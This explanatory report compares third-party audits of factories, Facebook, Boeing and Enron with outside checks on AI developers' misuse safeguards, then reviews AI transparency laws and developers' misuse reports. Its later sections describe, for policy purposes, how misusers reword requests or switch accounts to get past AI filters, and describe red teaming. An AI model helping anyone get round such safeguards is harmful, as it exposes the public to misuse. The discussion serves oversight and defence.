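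To see what auditors did under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of control plants near the end of the second year. The auditors of those plants didn't know about these visits, and the results had no effect on their pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the figures for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and placed 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

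The back-check readings did not cluster under the limit, which rules out two innocent explanations for the clustering in the auditors' readings. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or a friendly regulator had set the limit slightly above what they already emitted, the back-checks would have clustered too.

A small invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose auditors A and B both report on five plants, and a college then measures each plant again:

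| Plant | Back-check | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 138 | 100 |
| 2 | 155 | 142 | 148 |
| 3 | 210 | 145 | 225 |
| 4 | 320 | 147 | 300 |
| 5 | 130 | 140 | 125 |
| Average | 181 | 142.4 | 179.6 |

Both auditors passed plant 2, which the back-check found to be over the limit. B's reading differed from the back-check by seven milligrams, which ordinary day-to-day variation could explain. A also passed plants 3 and 4, and reported the two clean plants as dirtier than they were. An auditor who only wanted to flatter the client would have no reason to overstate a clean plant's pollution, but one who never took a sample would, because a reading just under the limit is a convenient number to invent. The real back-checks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported.

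Duflo and colleagues turned such differences into a score:

accuracy score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-checks

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. In the example, the standard deviation is about 89, so A's average score is −0.43 and B's is −0.02. The real control group averaged −0.30 across all pollutants. But errors can cancel out in an average. If A's five plants had really averaged 142, A would have scored almost zero with five invented numbers. The spread would still reveal the invention, because A's readings cover a range of nine milligrams and the back-checks cover a range of 230.

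Back-checking one plant in five will usually catch an auditor who falsifies results often, but not one who does it once. An auditor who falsifies the results of one plant has an 80% chance of escaping a back-check. If the auditor does it at 15 plants, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a check, the chance of escaping every check is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%.

### The same firms reported differently

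The new rules removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, or false compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

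The first three rows cover all pollutants and count readings rather than plants. Each plant had about seven readings, so an auditor could report one pollutant falsely and another correctly. The last two rows show that auditors still made up some readings after the reform, since they reported far more dust readings in the suspicious band than the back-checks found.

Some firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, so the result does not seem to come just from better auditors volunteering for the better-paid scheme. The firms could evidently do honest work, and they did it where the rules rewarded it. The effect is much larger than the 8% difference that Short and colleagues found between social audits paid for by factories and by buyers, but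 the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid.

More honest auditing can't help with plants that auditors never visit. In any one year, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report, and the reform didn't change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants skipped the audits under the old rules.

### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

In the final survey, plants in the reform group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the experiment, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants, which suggests a broader effect than the journal article does.

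The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to believe the high readings because the plants had been caught polluting before and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and many of them remained over the limit. Truthful audits gave these plants a reason to act because the regulator was far more likely to take severe action against extreme pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so plants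 slightly over the limit faced little risk.

A later experiment in Surat, described by J-PAL, more clearly separates the effect of measuring pollution from the effect of attaching consequences to it. All 344 factories in the experiment had meters that continuously reported their dust emissions to the regulator. Half, chosen at random, joined a market in which they had to hold permits for what they emitted. Their emissions fell by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Since the other factories had meters too, the difference came from putting a price on the pollution.

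### Which of the changes mattered?

Plants in the reform group got all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged 473 plants too few to test the changes separately, and they doubted that the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant will pick a lenient one. If a lottery picks the auditor but nobody checks the results, the plant can offer a bribe. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditor has a reason to skip it.

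The auditors' bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution in the reform group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The control group showed no such jump. Something else might have changed at the turn of the year, but the timing fits the bonuses well.

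The evidence on back-checks alone is more tentative. When the colleges first visited control plants, auditing firms that had just had a client checked began to report more accurately at other control plants, probably because they realised they could be checked there too. Higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the results, because firms that worked in both groups had the extra income but kept misreporting at the control plants.

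The researchers estimate that the reform cost around $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to show how the system works over time, because the people who do the back-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Gujarat left out the back-checks

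In 2012, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks for the whole state. The changes needed court approval because a court had created the audits, and that approval came in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice.

The 2015 guidelines also said that someone would double-check the auditors' work, according to 3ie's summary of the study. As of 2019, however, officials were only checking the reports, and nobody was going back to the factories to repeat the measurements. This is a clear case of policy–practice decoupling, the problem the reform was meant to fix. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the others for later. 3ie suspected that the cause was a shortage of staff or money, or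 the influence of existing auditors.

CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, gives limited evidence of the results. The national auditor examined audit reports for 2017–18 and 2018–19 on 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries quite unlike the small textile plants in the experiment. It found chimney readings that did not match the regulator's own inspections or the factories' continuous monitors, and noted that the audit reports were not public. The mismatches don't prove that the auditors made up numbers, because emissions vary and the measurements may date from different days. Back-checks within a few days of the audits would have helped to settle the question, but the state had meanwhile abolished 223 of the regulator's posts, which made it harder to send inspectors.

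The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) announced in a circular that it would select auditors at random, pay them itself, and exempt factories that submitted an audit from routine inspections. But 3ie reported in 2019 that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the Gujarat model, had changed its system.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. They require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the sites they audit, but leave their fees to later guidelines. A new agency is to monitor auditors' performance, though the rule that sets out its duties doesn't mention repeat measurements. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of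 interest created by how auditors are paid, and that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. It's unclear how that fits with random assignment. In June 2026 the environment minister presented the audits as mandatory for industry, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

State regulators will also need staff to act on the reports. Mongabay India cites government figures showing that 5,671 of the regulators' 11,562 approved posts were vacant in 2025.

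### A contract that brands could not ignore

The Gujarat reform depends on a regulator that punishes at least the worst offenders. More truthful auditors would not have helped at Rana Plaza, where Loblaw did nothing about the illegal floors that its auditor had photographed. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, signed in May 2013, was meant to impose consequences on brands that ignored what inspectors found.

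More than 200 brands eventually signed the five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi members. Unlike a code of conduct, it was a binding contract. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the decision.

The brands paid for an inspection body under a board with equal numbers of company and union representatives. Its engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety. They had to send their report to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives within two weeks, and publish it with any repair plan within six. The plan set a deadline for each repair. A factory that refused to make repairs received warnings, and after that every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. In return, the brands had to make sure their suppliers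 could afford the work, through prices, loans or other help. Workers could refuse to enter a building they thought was dangerous and complain directly to the Accord.

The inspectors found dangers that years of social audits had missed. In the first year, they identified more than a dozen buildings at risk of structural failure, and the factories evacuated them immediately, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *The Lesson of Rana Plaza*. The inspectors were the first qualified safety engineers to enter most of the factories. The consortium, an American labour-rights group, credits the Accord with eliminating major hazards at more than 1,600 factories and making 2.5 million workers safer. It had campaigned for the agreement and wanted brands to extend it, so its summary favours the Accord. "Eliminating" is also too strong for the first five years, because by 2018 factories had completed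 roughly 85% of the repairs required after the first inspections, and most had missed deadlines.

Factories probably became safer in large part because their owners feared losing customers. A policy brief by IGC (2025), a research centre for economic growth in developing countries, attributes the success of the safety upgrades largely to buyers requiring them and being ready to end orders if a factory didn't comply. It gives the same explanation for the success of the Alliance, a parallel scheme led by North American retailers. The unions also put pressure on the brands, taking two of them to arbitration in 2016 for not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both settled, one for $2.3 million.

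The Accord's first inspections, however, did not cover boilers, which were the government's responsibility. The Accord began to inspect them only after the explosion at Multifabs.

### Owners, the government and the successors

Factory owners complained that they were paying for expensive repairs while the brands kept demanding lower prices. They also objected that a body answerable to foreign companies and unions could cut a factory off from a large share of its customers. The government regarded factory inspection as its own job and wanted its agencies to take over.

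After a factory owner sued, Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its local operation by the end of November 2018. The deadline was postponed several times, and in May 2019 the Accord and the garment manufacturers' association agreed on a handover. In June 2020 a new Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Its board has equal numbers of representatives from the brands, the unions and the factory owners, so the owners now help to run the body that inspects their factories.

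The brands' contract with the unions continued separately. A second Accord took effect in 2018. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that it extended safety committees and training to all covered factories and widened the scope to related industries. It also gave more support to workers' right to organise over safety. An International Accord replaced it in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises fire had shown how weak certification was. The parties renewed that agreement in 2023.

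### Who paid for safer factories?

The owners' complaint about prices had some merit. Anner, a labour researcher, calculated that the price brands paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% after Rana Plaza. The brands had promised to make repairs affordable, but the average supplier had to fund them while earning less per garment.

Workers may have borne some of that cost. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare garment workers with people in other industries before and after the collapse. Employers increased sick leave and improved some safety measures, and women's wages rose at first. But by 2016, according to a summary of the study, women's wages were 20% lower than changes in other industries would predict, and the share of workers with a written contract was 19 percentage points lower.

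Jobs may also have been lost. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compared Bangladesh's garment industry with a statistical estimate of how it would have developed without the disaster and the campaign that followed. It found 33.3% fewer factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer jobs by 2017 than the estimate.

These losses are large, but neither study isolates the Accord's effect. The minimum wage rose in the same period, and brands became more reluctant to use small subcontractors. Some buyers might have left after a disaster of that size even without a safety agreement. Some factory closures were also intended, because inspectors had found the buildings unfit to work in. The studies give good reason to ask who pays for repairs before praising an inspection scheme. They don't show how many jobs the Accord eliminated, or that the same safety gains would have been possible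 without it.

### Workers as a permanent source of evidence

The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms around 2011, relies on the workers, who are there every day, because even an independent inspector sees a workplace on only a few days a year. It grew out of a campaign by the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation. Large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart sign binding agreements with the coalition to pay a small premium on the produce, which goes towards the workers' wages, and to stop buying from any farm that the program suspends.

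Workers learn their rights from other workers during paid time and can phone in a complaint at any hour. A farm that punishes someone for complaining breaks the code. The Fair Food Standards Council, a separate monitoring organisation, answers the calls, investigates the complaints and audits the farms. Its auditors aim to interview at least half of the workers at each farm.

This makes coaching much less useful. A manager can rehearse answers with the staff for one inspection, but would find it hard to keep everyone quiet for a whole season. An investigator who already knows about a complaint knows which payslips to ask for. By contrast, the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network's *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* accuses ordinary social audit firms of undermining workers' testimony. It draws on three disputes over unpaid wages and severance at garment factories. By June 2025, workers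 had not received a satisfactory remedy in any of them. The network promotes agreements like the Fair Food Program, so it isn't neutral.

Complaint figures are hard to interpret even when the complaints are genuine. A rise may mean more abuse or more trust in the phone line, and a farm with no complaints may be well run or may have workers who are too afraid to complain. Nobody has assigned farms to the program at random, so it's difficult to separate the program's effect from differences in the kinds of farms and buyers that joined.

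### Features with an experiment behind them

The reformed schemes in Gujarat, Bangladesh and Florida stopped businesses from choosing their own inspectors. A business that received a bad finding also risked losing its electricity or its customers. The evidence for these features, and for others that only some of the schemes had, varies a good deal.

Publishing results has the least evidence behind it. The Accord published its inspection reports, but it changed so much else at the same time that nobody can say what publication added. The Indian state of Maharashtra has tried publication more directly by publicly rating polluting plants from one to five stars. Pilot results, which J-PAL describes as preliminary, suggest that a public rating makes the regulator more likely to send a plant a notice with legal force.

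| Feature | Where it existed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected site can't choose its inspector | Gujarat, the Accord, Fair Food | Experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| The inspector's pay doesn't depend on passing the site | Gujarat, the Accord, Fair Food | The same experiment and package |
| Someone else repeats a random sample of the measurements | Gujarat, during the experiment | The same experiment and package |
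| More accurate inspectors earn more | Gujarat, in the experiment's second year | Before-and-after comparison within the experiment |
| Bad results cost the site something | Gujarat, the Accord, Fair Food | Experiment in Surat for a price on emissions; individual cases for lost customers |
| Anyone can read the findings | The Accord | Single case, plus the pilot in Maharashtra |
| Workers can report problems between visits | The Accord, Fair Food | Two cases, no experiment |
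| A binding contract obliges buyers to act | The Accord, Fair Food | Two cases, no experiment |

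## How far does the comparison with factories carry over to AI companies?

AI developers now control outside checks much as factory owners did before the reforms. A developer decides who may see anything beyond the public product. It usually issues the testers' accounts, so it knows when testing starts and which traffic belongs to the test. It can also narrow the contract, as Loblaw did when it bought the "basic audit". Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

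Three failures outside the garment industry resemble the AI case more closely. They concern a company's data practices, a piece of flight software and a set of accounts, none of which an inspector could judge by walking through a building.

### Facebook wrote the test it passed

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, according to the Daily Herald, although the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

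PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" in the two years to February 2017. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, notes that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the data of 87 million users. The consultancy had paid a researcher to collect Facebook data in 2014 and 2015. The SEC, the US financial regulator, alleges in *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019) that Facebook discovered the misuse in 2015 but for more than two years kept telling investors only that such misuse could happen.

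The type of assessment helps explain how PwC could miss this. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, found that Facebook and Google both chose an "attestation", in which managers describe their programme and the assessor looks for evidence that the description is true. Gray quotes a security expert who compared this kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its programme was based on nine assertions by managers and 61 controls.

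An attestation can show that a company broke its own rules but will rarely show what those rules left out. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen app developers before giving them user data, and that it often based enforcement of its policies against them on its own financial interest.

In 2019, after the scandal and during a new FTC investigation, PwC reversed itself. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC could not complete its next assessment but wrote that it would have found the controls ineffective, partly because Facebook lacked a proper procedure for handling misuse of data by outsiders. PwC probably looked harder once people knew there were problems. The controls may have got worse since 2017, but the FTC's complaint describes problems that went back years.

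The FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order that requires the assessor to gather facts and run tests independently instead of relying mainly on what managers assert. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. MLex reported in 2021 that an assessment under the new order found "gaps and weaknesses". In 2023, the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused the company of misleading parents about a messaging app for children (Fortune, 2023).

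AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its framework would repeat PwC's mistake. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and also to compare the company with regulations and industry best practice.

### Boeing's own experts had seen the danger

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check aircraft on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans covering MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions and could be triggered by a single sensor's reading. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346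 people.

Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In 2015 one representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead the software, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

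The representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

The committee's report was written by Democratic staff and is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the representatives enough independence. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which makes the 737 MAX a deadly example of means–ends decoupling. The OIG also noted the FAA's excellent historical safety record. The agency had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, so delegation alone can't explain the failure.

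An AI developer's staff likewise run many of its safety tests and read its incident reports, so they may know about a weakness long before an outsider finds it. An auditor therefore needs a way to hear from them without going through managers who have a product to release. Government auditors would also need protection from their own managers, because the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists at Boeing's request.

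### Enron paid its auditor twice

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. A partner who challenged Enron's accounting risked both payments.

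Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, but it let companies keep paying for their own audits.

The ban was a sensible precaution, though Enron's collapse doesn't prove that the consulting fees caused the bad audits. The $25 million audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep the client happy, and accounting researchers have since found mixed evidence on whether consulting makes auditors more lenient. The risk for AI is more specific, because a firm that helps a developer design a safeguard and later audits it is judging its own work, even if its fee is small.

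### Where AI is easier to check than a factory

A factory inspector can't enter without the owner's permission, but anyone with an account can test a deployed model by querying it, and can repeat the test the next day from a different account. These queries test the model and its automatic filters, but not the decisions of the staff who review suspicious users. A developer may also mistake a tester for an attacker and ban them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith research, provided auditors follow established practice.

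AI companies can also keep better records than factories. Auditors in Asian factories had to work out which of two sets of books was real, whereas a developer's servers can record every conversation automatically, and software can search millions of them. Forging records on that scale would be far harder than falsifying a fire-training list. But the logs don't cover all use. Some business customers negotiate for their conversations not to be stored, and a developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers gets no logs of that use.

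There are also few frontier developers, whereas Short and colleagues' study alone covered 5,819 factories. An investigation lasting 100 staff days was exceptional in a factory, but companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford one every year. But with so few developers, an auditor who offends one may lose a large share of the market, and a researcher can't divide a dozen companies into two random groups and expect a result as clear as the one from the trial of 473 plants in Gujarat.

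### Where AI is harder

Unlike a factory fire, people who misuse AI look for gaps in the safeguards, and they reword their requests or switch accounts when a safeguard stops them.

Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. Someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, unless the person opens another account. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal, but the example shows why testing the filter alone can make the whole system seem safer or less safe than it is. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system.

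Auditors of AI companies also lack witnesses like the farmworkers who phone in complaints to the Fair Food Program. A scam victim usually doesn't know whether the scammer used AI, let alone which company's model. Police, banks and child-protection groups see some of the harm, and the developer's employees see some of the misuse, but none of them can replace workers who know firsthand about a violation such as a locked fire exit.

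RINA argued that two months were enough for Ali Enterprises to change after its audit, and AI systems change much faster. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or users change their behaviour. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

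The 737 MAX shows what can happen without such a rule. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove mentions of the software from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to this didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of the harms that safety frameworks address, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, may not have happened yet, so a clean record is weak evidence that a company's prevention works. If such attacks occurred at random about once a year on average, three years would pass without one 5% of the time, so three years without an attack can't rule out a rate that most people would find intolerable. Garment factory inspectors, by contrast, had earlier fires and collapses to learn from, even if the industry ignored some of them.

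Publishing reports is also riskier for AI companies, because a list of requests that get past a filter helps attackers in a way that a fire-safety report does not. AI companies therefore can't simply copy the Bangladesh Accord's policy of publishing every inspection report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to everyone else. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

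### Paying someone to break in

Penetration testing, a method from computer security, is a better way to test safeguards against adaptive attackers than an inspection is. A company hires specialists to attack its systems within agreed limits. If they get in, they document each step so that the company's engineers can repeat the attack and fix the weakness. AI developers use a similar method, called red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output or get round its safeguards.

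Gray quotes an example of the difference from an attestation. One assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while another tries to set a weak password and sees whether the system accepts it. The second assessor can discover that the policy exists only on paper. PwC could have tested Facebook in a similar way by registering an app, breaking the rules on user data and seeing whether anyone noticed.

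Penetration testers also have better incentives than social auditors. An auditor who reports too many violations may lose the client, whereas a tester who never finds a way in will have trouble justifying the fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms, which answers the objection that AI companies hold too many secrets to let outsiders in.

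But the client still usually chooses the tester, sets the limits and keeps the report. A company that just wants a clean result to show its customers can order a short test of its best-protected system. Even if the testers do their best and fail to break in, the result shows only that one team couldn't do it in the time available. A successful attack is much stronger evidence because it proves that a weakness exists, although it doesn't show how often real attackers find it. Breaking a filter also doesn't test whether staff would refer a dangerous user to the police.

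### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn that without clearer standards and more independent auditors, AI auditing may turn into "audit washing", where a company gains a reputation for safety without doing the work. They consider it "fanciful at this stage" to expect audits of algorithms to function like established financial audits, though financial audits can fail too, as Enron's did.

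A weak audit can do harm by reassuring customers who would otherwise have been careful, or a regulator that would otherwise have investigated. It can also become a legal defence. Gray cites a 2015 dissent by FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, who argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If that view prevailed, companies would have a strong incentive to hire lenient assessors.

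The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a version of the same paper, gives two examples. Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the period the assessment covered. Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors' final report in 2020 was independent and scathing, but Facebook promised only to adopt some of the recommendations.

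The second example is less persuasive as a case of audit washing. The audit may have changed too little, but it produced 89 pages of public criticism of Facebook and led to unfavorable headlines.

Defenders of imperfect audits reply that waiting for good ones leaves the public with only the company's word. Even poor audits have produced useful evidence, such as the photographs of illegal floors at Rana Plaza. Auditors also need practice, and companies need to get used to opening their records. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose should keep readers from mistaking a limited check for a thorough one.

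A weak audit does little damage if people know how weak it is. Under the old rules in Gujarat, auditors reported 85% of pollution readings as within the limit, when only 56% were. Even if they passed every compliant reading, a pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66% (56 ÷ 85). People who knew this could still have made some use of the reports, but those who took a pass as proof would have been wrong at least a third of the time. Under the new rules, at most 93% of passes were correct (62 ÷ 67).

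The defenders are therefore right when a report states what the auditor examined and how reliable the method is, and when nobody gives up a stronger check in exchange. Goodman and Trehu are right when the public learns only whether the company passed, or when passing protects the company from investigation. PwC's 2017 assessment of Facebook is closer to what they describe. It was one of the FTC's main ways of monitoring the company, and it was favourable even though it covered a period in which Facebook allegedly already knew of the misuse. Nobody knows whether the FTC would have investigated sooner without it, but the agency reopened its case only after the scandal became public in March 2018.

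A limited audit of an AI developer is worth having now if it openly lists its gaps. Lawmakers should be much more sceptical of a certificate that a company offers as a reason not to regulate it, at least until someone has measured how often such certificates are wrong.

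## What can published safety documents show, and what can they not show?

Most of what the public knows about misuse prevention comes from documents that AI developers write themselves. Developers published these by choice for years, but California now requires the largest developers to publish some of them. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits. The EU has a voluntary code backed by a binding law.

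### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires the most from those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new or substantially changed model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card.

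Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow. They also have to keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone.

Companies report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary of anonymised and combined figures.

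New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that aligned it with California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs in a few useful ways. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to write further rules.

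The EU's AI Act imposes duties on everyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each such model. They must publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials see much more than Californian officials do, but the public may learn less from the EU's rules than from California's.

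| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories; the safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What the public sees | Framework; risk summary with each model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
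| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

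California's maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The amendments also made assessments of models used inside the company confidential and required companies to report some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm, so a company need not report every near miss.

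### Most misuse falls outside the American laws

Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

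The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not meet the laws' definition, because the killer murdered eight people and the model did none of the listed things. Romance scams, covert propaganda and child sexual abuse material would not meet it either. Even a billion-dollar cyberattack would probably fall outside it if a human directed the model throughout. The laws cover some of the worst misuse, but the public still depends on what developers decide to publish about the kinds that police and banks see every week.

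### What "disrupted" means

Developers describe everyday misuse mainly by publishing totals of banned accounts and case studies of people they caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, contains case studies of operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Such case studies help other companies and the police learn what attackers are trying, but they provide much less evidence of how well the safeguards work.

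According to the report, Anthropic's investigators "disrupted" the activity in every case. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic explains that to disrupt means to ban the accounts involved and so cut off their access to Claude. The word therefore doesn't show what the operators did next, or whether a fraud failed or a propaganda campaign ended.

The report's other general statements can be sorted in the same way:

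| Statement | Place on the chain | What a reader would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators identified operations that tried to misuse Claude | Activity | The number of such operations, including those nobody noticed |
| They disrupted each one | Output | The share that returned or switched to another model |
| They used the findings to strengthen safeguards | Activity | How often the same method worked before and after |
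| They shared intelligence "where appropriate" | Activity | The number of cases they didn't share, and what recipients did with the rest |

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) highlights the claim that only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone used a model's answers to train a rival system. The low number might mean that the stronger safeguards on those models work, or it might reflect limited access. The public could not use Fable until June 2026, more than halfway through the period covered, and the US government ordered it suspended within days. To compare the models fairly, a reader would need to know how many people used each one and for how long.

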